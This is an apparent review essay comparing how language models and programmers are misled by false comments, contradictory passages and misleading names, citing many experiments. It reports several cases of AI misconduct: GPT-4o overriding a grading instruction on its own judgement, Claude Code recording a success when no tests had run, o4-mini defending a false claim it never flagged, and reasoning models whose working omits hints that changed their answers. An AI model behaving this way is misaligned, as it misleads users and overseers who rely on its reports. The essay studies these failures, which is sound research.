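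The plausible passages came from existing collections in which published sources disagree, so they contradicted the model but were not necessarily false. The researchers also had GPT-4o write implausible versions.

Conflict between a passage and the model's own knowledge made little difference to copying. When GPT-5.2 was told to use only its own knowledge, its accuracy was 89.2% with a passage that agreed with that knowledge, 33.7% with a plausible passage that contradicted it, and 71.8% with an implausible one. It followed text that the user had told it to ignore, much as DeepSeek-V3 did with false comments in CodeCrash.

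GPT-5.2 also made the opposite mistake, relying on what it had learned in training when it had to answer only from the passage. Its accuracy on this task was about 31 points lower when the passage was implausible than when it matched what the model had learned. This is evidence against the idea that models accept everything they are given.

Making a passage more convincing by adding an explanation of why its answer was right raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy from 70.2% to 85.5% on questions about the passage, but lowered it from 25.7% to 4.1% on questions testing the model's own knowledge.

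A model that doesn't follow the text it is given can make mistakes when grading other models' answers. Sun and colleagues told GPT-4o to accept the reference answer and not to check facts. One question asked whether people can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer was yes. The answer being graded also said yes, but it repeated a passage's advice to put motor oil on the tooth. GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous. A warning would have been useful, but the grade was supposed to record only whether the two answers matched.

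### Telling the model which source to trust

An instruction to check a passage can make models more likely to adopt false answers if it also gives the passage priority. Lai and Huang told models to verify whether a passage was sufficient and trustworthy, but to treat it as the primary basis for the answer. On older events, o4-mini's adoption of false answers rose from 33.9% to 87.0%, and GPT-5.1's from 42.7% to 74.8%. GPT-5.1's accuracy with true passages also fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, mostly because it declined to answer.

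Giving the passage priority seems to be the main cause. On the most recent questions, all five models tested gave even more false answers when the prompt gave the passage priority without asking for a check. The prompts also differed in other wording, so the comparison isn't exact.

The models could still produce the right answers, just as models that stopped correcting false premises in routine tasks could still correct them elsewhere. Another prompt warned that the passage might be deliberately misleading and told the model to rely on its own knowledge if the two conflicted. With this prompt, GPT-5.1 recovered 546 of the 552 correct answers about older events that it had given up under the checking prompt, and accuracy with true passages stayed within 1 point of its original level. The warning helped much less with recent events, where o4-mini still adopted 75.2% of the false answers.

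Lai and Huang also looked at 31 questions in the newer set that o4-mini had answered correctly until the checking prompt led it to adopt a false answer. In one, it changed its date for the end of Windows 10 support from October 14, 2025 to October 10, 2028. When they asked again and told it to state what it knew and assess whether the passage agreed before answering, it still gave the false answer in 27 cases. It never flagged a conflict, and in some of its longer replies it argued that the false claim was right.

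## How programmers and other readers compare

A person might accept the same false comment that a model accepts. No experiment seems to have given people and models the same contradictory documentation, so they can only be compared indirectly. Some studies tested only people, using material much like what models were given. Others gave people and models the same code, but without false documentation.

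### Programmers checking assertions

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues tested 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers. The programmers judged assertions, which are lines of code that check a condition at some point in a program and raise an error if it is false. Each person saw ten functions, along with each function's docstring and an assertion about its return value. Older OpenAI models wrote the assertions, about half of which were wrong.

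The researchers asked the programmers to assume that the function was correct, so they only had to decide whether the assertion fitted it. The models in TRACE faced an added difficulty, because either the documentation or the code could be at fault.

| Assertion | Judged correct | Judged incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 73.9% | 26.1% |
| Incorrect | 51.0% | 49.0% |

They accepted slightly more than half of the incorrect assertions, no better than chance. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 for both correct and incorrect assertions, whether or not they judged them correctly. Stated confidence was a similarly poor guide to accuracy for most of the models in TRACE.

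Ulfat and colleagues subtracted false alarms from the models' detection rates, and the same subtraction works for the programmers. They rejected 49% of the faulty assertions and 26% of the sound ones, a net gain of about 23 percentage points. The models' net gains were 14 to 43 points for faults in code and 55 to 77 points for faults in documentation. An assertion is closer to code than to prose, so the programmers' result looks roughly like the models' result for code. The materials differ too much for a more exact comparison.

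One of the functions returns the elements that two lists share, in order and without repeats. With its variables renamed, it looks like this:

```python
def common(a, b):
    """Return sorted unique common elements for two lists."""
    shared = set()
    for x in a:
        for y in b:
            if x == y:
                shared.add(x)
    return sorted(shared)
```

This is the incorrect assertion, in which `result` stands for the value that the function returned:

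```python
assert result == sorted([x for x in a if x in b and result.count(x) == 1])
```

Suppose `a` is `[1, 1, 2]` and `b` is `[1, 4]`. The function correctly returns `[1]`. The assertion builds its own list from the elements of `a` that are also in `b` and occur exactly once in the function's result. The number 1 meets both conditions and appears twice in `a`, so the assertion expects `[1, 1]` and fails.

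Only 10% of the people who saw this assertion recognised that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw a correct assertion for the same function accepted it. These figures are rough, because only about 14 people on average judged each assertion. The error is easy to miss because the docstring specifies "unique" elements and `== 1` looks like the check for that, although it counts elements in the wrong list.

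Kaufman and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap between correct and incorrect assertions. People may be inclined to accept what an AI system writes, or finding an error may take more work than confirming there is none. The experiment can't test the first explanation because it had no assertions written by people. The response times support the second. Programmers who caught an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, and those who missed it took 97. For correct assertions, right and wrong answers took about the same time (103 and 108 seconds).

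However, people rejected most assertions about the function `match_parens`, whether they were right or wrong. 82% recognised the incorrect assertion, but only 18% accepted the correct one. People therefore tended to accept assertions on average, but made the opposite error on some functions.

The researchers found no evidence that years of programming, skill in Python, practice with assertions or use of language models predicted accuracy.

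### Comments that left something out

Most of the assertions came with a comment explaining them in English. The comment was exact, too strict, too loose, or both too strict and too loose. A comment that was too loose left out something the assertion checked. For the function above, it might mention that the elements are sorted and come from both lists, but not that they are unique.

Kaufman and colleagues preregistered a prediction that comments would help, but even exact comments produced no significant improvement over having no comment. Comments that were too loose made people significantly less accurate than exact ones did, and raised their confidence to 4.25 out of 5, compared with 3.99 without a comment. Accuracy was 54.3% with loose comments and 62.7% with none, but that difference is only suggestive.

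The researchers report no such effect for comments that were outright wrong. Macke and Doyle found nearly the reverse in models: incorrect documentation did great harm, and incomplete documentation made no significant difference. A loose comment contains nothing false that would make a person stop and look again, which might explain the human result. But Macke and Doyle's documentation described the code that the model had to understand, while the comments in the human study described an assertion that the reader could also see. The evidence for the human effect is also modest (p = 0.037, uncorrected for testing several kinds of comment).

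A student thesis, *Investigating the Effect of Code Comments on Source Code Comprehension*, similarly found that readers given well-written comments thought they understood the code better. Their test scores were about the same as those of readers given other comments or, if anything, slightly lower.

### How the programmers reasoned

To find out why people missed errors, Kaufman and colleagues had ten more programmers think aloud while judging assertions for five of the functions. In 31 of the 50 judgements, the programmer read the English description first, then read the code to confirm it. In seven, they started from the code, and in ten they moved back and forth between the two.

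The programmers in the study checked assertions in five ways. They compared the assertion with the function clause by clause, traced the flow of data, tried an example that should pass, looked for an example that would make the assertion fail, or relied on intuition. Most programmers used several of these methods.

Comparing the docstring with the assertion clause by clause works well when the assertion lacks something. One programmer immediately noticed that an assertion never checked whether its inputs were whole numbers. This method works badly for the assertion about shared elements, because every word of the docstring seems to have a counterpart in the code. A failing example such as `[1, 1, 2]` exposes that error immediately.

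But programmers mostly looked for failing examples when they already had doubts. They used one in 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion incorrect, and in 14 of those 18 they were confirming a suspicion they had formed in some other way. If nothing looked wrong, they often had no reason to look for one. Intuition was their least reliable method, playing a part in 12 judgements, including 7 of the 11 they got wrong.

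The ten programmers were right 78% of the time, while people in the main experiment averaged about 58% on the same five functions. Talking through the problem may have made the programmers more careful, much as writing out their reasoning helped the models in CodeCrash. But the programmers also knew a researcher was listening, always had an exact comment, and saw a slightly different mix of right and wrong assertions, so the gap is only weak evidence that talking helped.

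### False comments and misleading names

The human study closest to CodeCrash is a student thesis, *When Comments and Code Diverge*. Bakhuizen and Landelius (2019) tracked the eye movements of 35 engineering students as they read code, some of it with deliberately incorrect comments. The incorrect comments led to misconceptions in many cases. Correct comments helped only when the code used library functions that the students didn't know. Otherwise, code with correct comments was no easier to read than code with none.

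This resembles the pattern in models more closely than the assertion study does, because a false comment can mislead a reader who would have understood the code without any comment.

The students in that study looked at comments and code about equally, but comments got a smaller share in a more detailed eye-tracking experiment. In *The effect of comments on program comprehension*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 computer science students reading 12 short Java programs, with and without comments. The comments stood to the right of the code on nearly every line. They drew about 23% of fixations, the brief pauses in which the eye takes in information, and most students looked at the code before the comment.

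All of these comments were accurate, but their effect varied widely. On a program that lists prime numbers, comments raised the share of right answers from 60% to 100% and cut the average time from 339 seconds to 189. On a program that finds a peak in a list of numbers, the share of right answers fell from 70% to 30%, and the average time rose from 191 seconds to 272. With 20 students split between the two versions, a change from 70% to 30% means about four people, so the result for any one program is uncertain. Still, students rated the comments as helpful more consistently than the comments helped them.

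Reading the code first might protect people from false comments, since they would already have some idea of what the code does. The experiment didn't test this, because none of its comments were false. People also don't always read the code first. Most of the programmers who thought aloud started with the English, perhaps because their functions had a docstring at the top. Abdelsalam and colleagues had removed such descriptions and put the comments at the side.

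People can also skip comments. Some of the students said they read comments selectively, depending on how well they already understood the code. In *Commenting Source Code*, Nielebock, Krolikowski and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with 18 students and 12 professionals in which the professionals tended to ignore comments while they worked. In their own study of 277 people, mostly professionals, comments mattered less for small tasks than the participants believed. Models have more trouble ignoring comments. In CodeCrash, telling them to do so hardly helped when they answered without writing out their reasoning.

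Skipping comments doesn't protect programmers completely. *Investigating the Impact of Code Comment Inconsistency on Bug Introducing* (2024) describes how researchers used a tool called iComment to detect inconsistencies between comments and code in Linux, Mozilla, Wine and Apache. Developers confirmed many of the inconsistencies it found, and some agreed that these could mislead people into introducing bugs. In Mozilla, two outdated comments had already led to bugs in later versions.

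Names mislead people as well. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021) reports an experiment by Avidan and Feitelson in which some of the original names in real code were worse for readers than consecutive letters of the alphabet. Presumably, the developers meant those names to be helpful. Shen and colleagues found that models also did better with placeholders than with misleading names.

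The 2021 paper also warns against experiments in which a function's name flatly contradicts its code, because participants then face an error to find, not just a poorly chosen name. The same warning applies to experiments on models. Many of the names in Shen and colleagues' study came from unrelated code, which is much cruder misdirection than a name that was once correct but is now out of date.

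### People and models reading the same disguised code

In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) directly compare students and language models on code with misleading names. They gave seven models tasks from an earlier experiment in which 50 computer science undergraduates predicted what short Python and JavaScript functions would return. Each function came in its original form and in several obfuscated forms, which behave identically but are harder to read. One form replaced the names with uninformative ones, and another with meaningful but misleading ones.

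| Reader | Original names | Uninformative names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 34% | 27% | 26% |
| Intermediate students | 45% | 43% | 38% |
| Experts | 40% | 44% | 56% |
| All students | 40% | 39% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64% | 64% | 52% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45% | 44% | 34% |

The two models in the table were the strongest of the seven. The better one beat the students as a whole on every version, but when the names were misleading, it lost 12 points, while the students lost about 2 and the experts gained 15. No model showed the same improvement as the experts. Le and colleagues take the experts' gain as a sign that they rely less on names and reason about the structure of the code.

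The experiment doesn't provide enough evidence for that conclusion. The "experts" were undergraduates who reported more programming experience than the others. Judging by their percentages, they gave only 27 answers to the versions with misleading names, 15 of them right, so the improvement could easily be chance. It would also be odd for misleading names to help anyone. If experts ignored names, they should do equally well with any of them.

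The models' drop in accuracy is better established, because each percentage comes from 500 runs. Those runs used 21 prompts, some of which left very little room for working, so the model could do better than 64%. But its accuracy still dropped when the researchers gave it a worked example and asked it to go through the code line by line. It then got 13 of the 20 functions right with the original names and 9 with misleading ones.

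The researchers also compared which tasks were hard for the models and for the students. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation with the students' accuracy was between 0.30 and 0.47 for the four reasoning models, and 0.10 or less for the other three. So the reasoning models tended to do worse on the tasks where the students did worse. This held even for one that got only about 5% of the answers right, so a similar pattern of difficulty doesn't mean similar ability.

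People and models may go wrong for different reasons. The researchers expected misleading names to produce confident mistakes in models, as they can in people. But on a larger set of 50 tasks without human participants, the models' confidence in their wrong answers rose on 24 tasks and fell on 26 when misleading names replaced uninformative ones. Effort also differed. The students slowed down as soon as the names lost their meaning, then took about the same time on the harder versions, while the models' written reasoning tended to get longer as the code became more obscure.

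None of these models had more than 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, so all of them are far smaller than the leading models of 2026. The experiment shows that misleading names can hurt a model more than they hurt a group of students, but not whether this is still true of a much stronger model.

### Surprise in brains and in models

Other researchers have compared what happens while people and models read, before either gives an answer. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2025) looked at small pieces of valid code that often confuse programmers. This line of Java is typical:

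```java
int R = 3 + V1++;
```

The code adds 3 to the current value of `V1`, then increases `V1` by one. A clearer version does this in two lines.

The human data came from an earlier experiment, in which 24 programmers worked out what such snippets would do while researchers recorded their eye movements and their brains' electrical activity. Roughly 400 to 800 milliseconds after the programmers looked at a confusing part, a signal at the front of the head grew stronger. Studies of ordinary reading associate this signal with words that are unexpected but still make sense. For example, a person who reads "he bought her a pearl necklace for her" expects a word like "collection" and shows the signal when the next word is "birthday".

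For the model, the researchers measured perplexity, which for a single token is one divided by the probability the model gave it. In one example, the highest perplexity in the critical part was 1 in the clear version and 555 in the confusing version, where the model gave the actual token a probability of about 0.2%.

The perplexity of the model (Qwen2.5-Coder-32B) correlated with the strength of the brain signal at 0.47 where the code was confusing, but at 0.05, effectively zero, in the clear versions. The researchers also used peaks in perplexity to search for confusing code automatically, and these peaks overlapped with 46 of the 72 constructs they had labelled as confusing.

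People and models thus tend to register something odd in the same places. This makes it less likely that models miss mismatches because they can't detect unusual text. But the code in this study was confusing, not false or contradictory. A brain signal doesn't show that the programmer understood the line or would have mentioned it to a colleague. Chen and colleagues found that a model could register a false claim as improbable and still go along with it. People might do the same, but Abdelsalam and colleagues didn't test for it.

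### Errors that ordinary readers miss

People overlook false statements in ordinary language even when they know the facts. The best-known example is the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" Many people answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. Erickson and Mattson described this effect in 1981, and psychologists call it the Moses illusion, or more generally a semantic illusion.

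Readers are more likely to miss a wrong word when it is close in meaning to the right one. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (Cai, Duan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a question that calls Snoopy, the comic strip dog, a black and white cat. Many people don't notice the error, but they are more likely to notice if the question calls him a mouse, because a mouse is less like a dog than a cat is. One explanation is that readers look for a good enough match in memory instead of comparing each word exactly with what they know. On this account, Moses is close enough to Noah because both are figures from the Old Testament.

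The habit makes some sense. Someone who asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark probably meant Noah, and "two" answers the question they meant to ask. People also repair garbled sentences this way. If they read that a mother "gave the candle the daughter", many conclude that the daughter received the candle and that somebody left out the word "to". They make this kind of repair less often with "gave the daughter to the candle", perhaps because people accidentally drop a word more often than they insert one.

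Cai and colleagues found the same difference in ChatGPT, which repaired 92% of the implausible sentences with a missing "to" and 56% of those with an extra one. Silently repairing an error helps when the guess is right, but when the guess is wrong, nobody learns that there was an error. DeepSeek made a similar repair when it interpreted the supposed 2008 launch of the Model S as the debut of a prototype.

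Two theories in psychology treat acceptance as the default. Daniel Gilbert argued that people believe a statement in the act of understanding it, and that rejecting it is a separate step that takes effort. Someone who is tired or distracted may never reach that step. Timothy Levine's truth-default theory holds that people presume others are honest until something makes them suspicious, which usually works because most messages are honest.

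The programmers who thought aloud partly fit both accounts, since they mostly searched for failing examples only after something had seemed wrong. The results for `match_parens` fit less well, because people rejected a correct assertion far more often than they accepted it. Both accounts are also theories about human minds, and a model that behaves the same way may do so for a different reason.

Cai and colleagues tested a January 2023 version of ChatGPT on semantic illusions. They told it to answer each question, or to reply "wrong" if it found an error, and showed it an example of such an error. ChatGPT flagged 13% of the close impostors, such as the cat, and 17% of the distant ones, such as the mouse. Vicuna, an open model from the same period, flagged about 2% of each.

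The researchers call ChatGPT's result humanlike because, like people, it caught more of the distant impostors. But the difference was only 4 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant after they removed items that earlier papers had used as examples. The more obvious result is that ChatGPT missed more than 80% of both kinds even when explicitly told to report them. This result is now mainly of historical interest. GPT-5.1 corrected nearly every false premise in a different set of questions, Chen and colleagues' bare requests.

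Some newer models still show a related effect. Readers can find an incoherent story coherent just because a later word matches an earlier one. Suppose Megan eats a pear and does not eat an apple, and the story then says she "again" eats an apple the next morning. "Again" is wrong because she hadn't eaten an apple before. But the story has already mentioned an apple, and experiments with Dutch readers found that this made the false continuation quicker to read. In one of them, it also made people more likely to find the story acceptable.

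Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, gave the Dutch stories to ten models and measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a word. A word with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3 bits. In the example above, the critical word is the final "apple". The average surprisal rose in the same order in all the models:

| What Megan ate earlier | What she did not eat | "Again" is | Surprisal at "apple" |
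|---|---|---|---|
| an apple | another apple | right | lowest |
| an apple | a pear | right | low |
| a pear | an apple | wrong | high |
| a pear | another pear | wrong | highest |

The models had higher surprisal when "again" was wrong, so they were sensitive to the contradiction. Mentioning an apple that Megan had left uneaten reduced the surprisal but didn't eliminate the effect. Surprisal from both models that the researchers compared with human readers also predicted how long people looked at the critical part of the story.

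Repetition could explain part of this more simply. Language models give a higher probability to any word that has already appeared in their input, whether or not it is relevant. The word "apple" may therefore be less surprising just because it is repeated, even if the model doesn't treat the story as more coherent. Takmaz and colleagues connect the two effects, suggesting that people and models both retrieve earlier material by its similarity to what they are reading, and that similar but wrong material interferes. Their experiment measured how well models predicted the next word, so it doesn't show whether a model would detect the error if asked what Megan had eaten.

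### Running the code, asking and remembering

Most of these experiments restricted people to reading. A programmer at work can also run the code, ask the person who wrote it, or remember that a particular file has been wrong before. A model without tools can do none of this in a single reply. People may be much safer from false documentation in practice than in experiments, but little of the evidence here measures that.

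Running the code on the lists `[1, 1, 2]` and `[1, 4]` would have exposed the faulty assertion about shared elements in seconds. None of these studies compared programmers who could run code with programmers who couldn't, so the size of this advantage is an assumption. The advantage also seems to have a limit, since Abdelsalam and colleagues cite a study in which some programmers used test output to reach right answers while still misunderstanding the code.

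*Leveraging Design-Aware Context in Large Language Models for Code Comment Generation* (2025) describes a more realistic task, in which 22 students with internet access repaired faulty programs. The researchers had models write comments before adding bugs to the code, so that the mismatch between comment and code would help students find the bug. The students knew that something in the file needed fixing, though, which a programmer reading a stale comment usually doesn't know.

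Coding agents can now run programs too, and some direct evidence suggests that this helps them. In Mehtiyev and colleagues' experiment, the agents almost always recovered from an outdated path, although Claude Code sometimes recorded a success when no tests had run. People can make the same mistake, and running a program helps them only if they read the result.

Running a program can't settle every mismatch, either. In the discount example, it wouldn't show what the shop meant to charge. A colleague could tell the programmer, but none of the experiments on people described here let participants consult anyone, so they don't show how often programmers would ask or whether the colleague would know. A model can ask its user if it has noticed the mismatch and the user is there to reply.

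The idea that memory helps programmers is also an assumption. A programmer who has spent an afternoon misled by a wrong comment may distrust the rest of the file, but no study here followed people long enough to test this. The outdated comments in Mozilla suggest that a team can't rely on one programmer's memory, because the next reader may be someone else. An agent starts a new session with no memory of being misled unless someone has written it down, and the agents Mehtiyev and colleagues tested never corrected the stale line.

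## What explains the behaviour across the experiments

People and models make some of the same mistakes with false text, but not necessarily for the same reasons. The research suggests five main causes for the models' mistakes, and each leads to different predictions.

- The model doesn't detect the mismatch. If this blindness were the whole cause, the model would also miss the mismatch when asked about it directly.
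- Reading a description is easier than simulating code. False text should then do most harm when the calculation is hard, and less harm when the model writes out its steps.
- Next-word training favours coherence. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a huge body of text, where sentences mostly agree with the ones before them. The model should then lean towards false statements in its context even when nothing tells it to trust them.
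- Later training rewards finishing the task and staying faithful to supplied documents. Acceptance should then depend on what the request asks for, and a different instruction should be able to reverse it.
- The model settles on an answer first and then writes an explanation to fit. The explanation should then leave out what actually influenced the answer.

### Why blindness is not enough

Xu and Wu found that Claude Code almost always reported the conflict between the instruction file and the code, yet mostly followed the outdated file. It reported the conflict in its final reply, so it may have detected it only after writing the new code. But it could still have revised that code then.

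It is also hard to explain why models accept false premises by saying they don't notice the error. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, models that had corrected a false premise in a bare request often accepted it within a routine task. They may have failed to use their knowledge during the task, but we would still need to explain why the task caused that failure.

Lai and Huang separated the questions each model could answer without a passage from those it couldn't. On questions about older events, the prompt to check the passage but treat it as the main source made o4-mini adopt false answers more often. The rate rose by 60 percentage points on questions it could answer alone and by 41 points on the others. For GPT-5.1, the increases were 37 and 14 points. The large increases on questions the models could answer suggest that a lack of knowledge isn't the only reason they adopt false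 answers.

The checking prompt also made models reject true passages. With the ordinary prompt, o4-mini had answered 877 of the older questions correctly whether the passage was true or false. With the checking prompt, it adopted the false passage's answer on 195 of these but declined to answer from the true one. A model that believed everything in its context would have answered from the true passages too. One question asked which caucus two members of the US Congress tried to form in April 2021. o4-mini accepted the invented "Freedom First Caucus", but gave no answer when the passage supported the real name, the America First Caucus.

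Failure to notice the mismatch is still a good explanation when a model can't do the reasoning needed to find it or has nothing to check the context against. GPT-4o missed most of the subtle contradictions in TRACE, and models can't recognise a plausible false report about events after their training.

Other failures occur because code is hard to simulate. In CodeCrash, false hints did more harm on harder functions and less when models worked step by step. But this difficulty doesn't explain every failure, since an agent can see that a project uses logging instead of `print` without simulating anything, and correcting a car's launch date involves no code.

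### The pull of words already in the context

Some of the pull towards false text arises because models are more likely to produce a word that has already appeared in the context. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) gave five models unfinished statements such as "Greece is located on the continent of". Llama 3.1 8B completed this one confidently and correctly, but it gave "Asia" a higher probability when the statement was preceded by "Japan is in Asia", or just the word "Asia".

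Even a randomly chosen, irrelevant word such as "Promotion" became more likely as the next word after it had appeared in the context, an effect Niu and colleagues call contextual entrainment. Such words usually started with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000, and appearing in the context could make them 10 to 100 times more likely. A hundredfold increase from one in 10,000 gives only one in 100, so entrainment alone rarely makes a stray word the answer.

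False statements had a stronger effect than true ones. "Japan is in Africa" raised the probability of "Africa" for Greece more than "Japan is in Asia" raised the probability of "Asia". If the models were discounting statements they could recognise as false, the true statements should have had the stronger effect.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, extended this to whole sentences. For a sentence of *n* tokens, they measured

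entrainment = (1/*n*) Σ [ log *P*(token | context and question) − log *P*(token | question alone) ]

Each token's probability also depends on the earlier tokens of the sentence. With natural logarithms, a value of 2 means that the context made each token about seven times as likely on average.

The researchers also tested whether the pull changed models' answers. In one condition, a model read a false statement such as "Tokyo is part of France" and then had to name Tokyo's country. They compared base models, trained only to predict the next word, with instruction-tuned versions, trained further to follow requests.

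| Model | Base, no context | Base, false statement | Tuned, no context | Tuned, false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 57% | 29% | 81% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79% | 22% | 79% | 55% |
| Mistral 7B | 67% | 38% | 81% | 65% |

The base models lost a lot of accuracy, so false context can mislead a model that hasn't been trained to be helpful. Instruction tuning reduced the loss but didn't eliminate it. Accepting falsehoods doesn't explain all of the loss, though, because the base version of Gemma did even worse, at 8%, after a *true* statement about a different subject. This suggests that almost any preceding sentence could lower its accuracy.

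Larger models were less likely to repeat most context sentences, but slightly more likely to repeat false statements about the subject of the question. Using a larger model therefore won't necessarily reduce this error.

These models divide attention among many heads, each of which separately gathers information from earlier tokens. Niu and colleagues found that 3% to 10% of the heads were associated with entrainment. When they set these heads' output to zero, the model answered much as it did without the context. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) discusses whether each kind of fact has its own such heads. If so, reducing entrainment might take a separate search for each kind. Liu and Chu found some shared heads. Turning off 2% to 4% of all heads roughly halved entrainment across 16 kinds of facts, with little loss of accuracy when there was no context.

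A model's internal states can contain information that something is wrong even while a repeated word still affects its predictions. In the experiment with Megan's apple, the models assigned a higher probability to a false continuation when the story had already mentioned an apple, but Takmaz and colleagues could also detect from the models' internal states whether a story was coherent.

Entrainment can't explain why a model accepts a claim instead of correcting it, because a correction usually repeats the claim's words. For example, "The Model S did not launch in 2008" contains the same wrong year as the sentence it corrects. Entrainment also can't explain why a note citing a "verified source" misled models more often than a hedged note with the same wrong answer.

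Kumar and Chopra produced the effect without a note. They added their endorsement direction to the models' internal states while the models answered plain trivia questions, and in four open models this flipped 16% to 59% of the right answers. An internal representation of endorsement can therefore change an answer even when the prompt has no added text for the model to repeat.

### Why training text might teach models to track truth

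Next-word training could also produce a more sophisticated kind of coherence. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, start from the idea that false statements tend to appear near other false statements. For example, a page that calls the Moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to also call the Earth flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can better predict the second.

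One experiment tests this with artificial training examples. Each example has the form *x y x′ y′*, where *x* and *x′* are subjects and *y* and *y′* are their attributes, as in "capital of France, Paris; Churchill's nationality, British". Both attributes are correct with probability *ρ* and random otherwise. A model that has learned the facts can therefore use the first pair to judge whether the second attribute is likely to be correct.

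With a very large number of possible attributes, this improves the model's average prediction of *y′* by

*H*(*ρ*) = −*ρ* log₂ *ρ* − (1 − *ρ*) log₂(1 − *ρ*) bits

The gain is 1 bit when half the examples are true and only about 0.08 bits when 99% are. A small one-layer model still learned to use it at 99%. It memorised the facts within about 1,000 training steps. After about 7,500 steps, it began to separate true examples from false ones internally. It still retained the facts, but it had learned to rely on them less after a false first attribute, so it gave the correct second attribute a lower probability.

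The small model does this by recalling the correct attribute of the first subject and comparing it with the one in the text. If they match, parts of the two vectors cancel and leave a shorter vector. A normalisation step then rescales the result to a standard length, which magnifies what remains and makes the next prediction more confident. If the attributes don't match, less cancels, and the prediction stays uncertain.

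Llama 3 8B behaved as this account predicts. When it completed statements about which language someone speaks, two false sentences placed before the statement made the correct answer 4.55 times less likely than two true ones did. Adding a direction that separates true from false statements raised the probability of the correct answer, even with the false sentences still in place.

The artificial data exaggerates how closely false statements cluster. Ravfogel and colleagues also examined news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. Two events from the same article were both false 0.09% of the time, about twice the 0.044% expected by chance. If one event was false, the chance that another was false rose from about 2% to about 4%. The labels are only a rough stand-in for false claims, because they mark whether the reported event happened. A correct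 report that an attack did not take place can therefore count as false. The researchers treat the small model as a proof of concept.

If the account is right, coherence pressure depends on the model first detecting a falsehood, which then makes further falsehoods more likely. Coherence pressure explains why the correct answer becomes less likely, but not why the model gives one particular wrong answer. Entrainment could explain that by making the wrong answer in the context more likely.

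### Truth relative to the surrounding text

*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways a model could use an assertion in a text. It could assume the assertion is true or rely on its own assessment of it. Suppose a text describes a picture with the words "Four children are playing in some water", and the model has to judge whether the children are wet. If the text instead calls that description incorrect, a model that follows the text should change its judgement.

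Schouten and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal state whether a statement is true. In models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, these estimates changed with the surrounding text, sometimes even when that text was irrelevant. Moving the representation of a premise along the truth direction could also change the estimate for a later statement. The truth direction therefore seems to play a part in how a model draws conclusions from its context.

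*How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) compared models' internal states before true and false answers. In four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, adding context generally moved the two states further apart. It also changed the direction from one to the other, and changed it more when the context contradicted what the model had learned. So false context doesn't simply blur the difference between true and false inside a model, but a clear internal separation isn't enough to predict which answer the model will give.

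A direction that tracks truth at the start of a conversation can reverse later. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) replayed a conversation in which a model gradually endorses the spiritual power of chakras and describes itself as a god. Gemma 3 27B's accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78% to 0%, and its internal "factuality" score for the answers also reversed. Its accuracy on basic science questions fell only from 99% to 95%.

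Lampinen and colleagues think role-play explains this better than a change of belief. When a script had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the scores switched back and forth with the speaker. Openly fictional stories had much less effect. The researchers used few conversations and didn't show that these internal changes caused the answers. Still, their results make it risky to read a truth probe as a record of what a model believes. A probe might register a false claim as true because the model is playing a role in which the claim is true.

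### What later training rewards

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) distinguishes whether an answer is factually correct from whether it is grounded in the context. An answer that follows a false document can be factually wrong but still acceptable by the second standard. Developers want models to be factually correct, but they also want grounded answers. A model that summarises a contract, for example, should report what the contract states, even if a clause seems odd.

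Later training could also favour accepting false context. During preference training, a model learns to produce answers that score highly with people, or with a program that predicts their ratings. Someone who asks for a formatted paragraph may prefer a reply that contains only the paragraph. If raters don't check the facts, correcting a date won't raise the model's score and may lower it by interrupting the task.

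The effects of wording fit this explanation well. Asking for "publication-ready" text made models accept far more false premises, and one sentence reversed the coding agents' choices. Neither change gave the models new information about which claim was true.

But this is indirect evidence, because a model can follow instructions for many reasons. Liu and Chu's comparison also counts against the idea that later training simply makes models more likely to accept what they are told, since the tuned models resisted false statements better than the base models. Perhaps tuning teaches a model to answer the question instead of continuing the nearby text, which helps when the false statement is separate from the request. When the request itself depends on a false claim, the same training could lead the model to accept that claim.

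To test this, researchers could give a base model and its tuned version the same false premises, both in standalone requests and inside tasks. Chen and colleagues didn't make that comparison, and Xu and Wu didn't compare their agents' models before and after training.

If training models to resist pressure led them to treat every contradiction as pressure, they would also reject a document that correctly updated what they had learned. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes unsupported yielding, in which a model gives up a right answer because the user objects without offering new information, from rational updating, in which it replaces a wrong answer after receiving relevant evidence. The paper warns that suppressing sycophancy can impair rational updating.

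### What written reasoning leaves out

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested whether a model's working shows what caused its answer. He gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions and added six kinds of hint, including ones that invite sycophancy. For the 10,276 cases in which a hint changed the answer, he checked whether the working acknowledged the hint's influence.

When something in the prompt changed their answer, the models acknowledged it in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. Young cites earlier results of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. A written explanation can therefore look complete but omit something that affected the answer.

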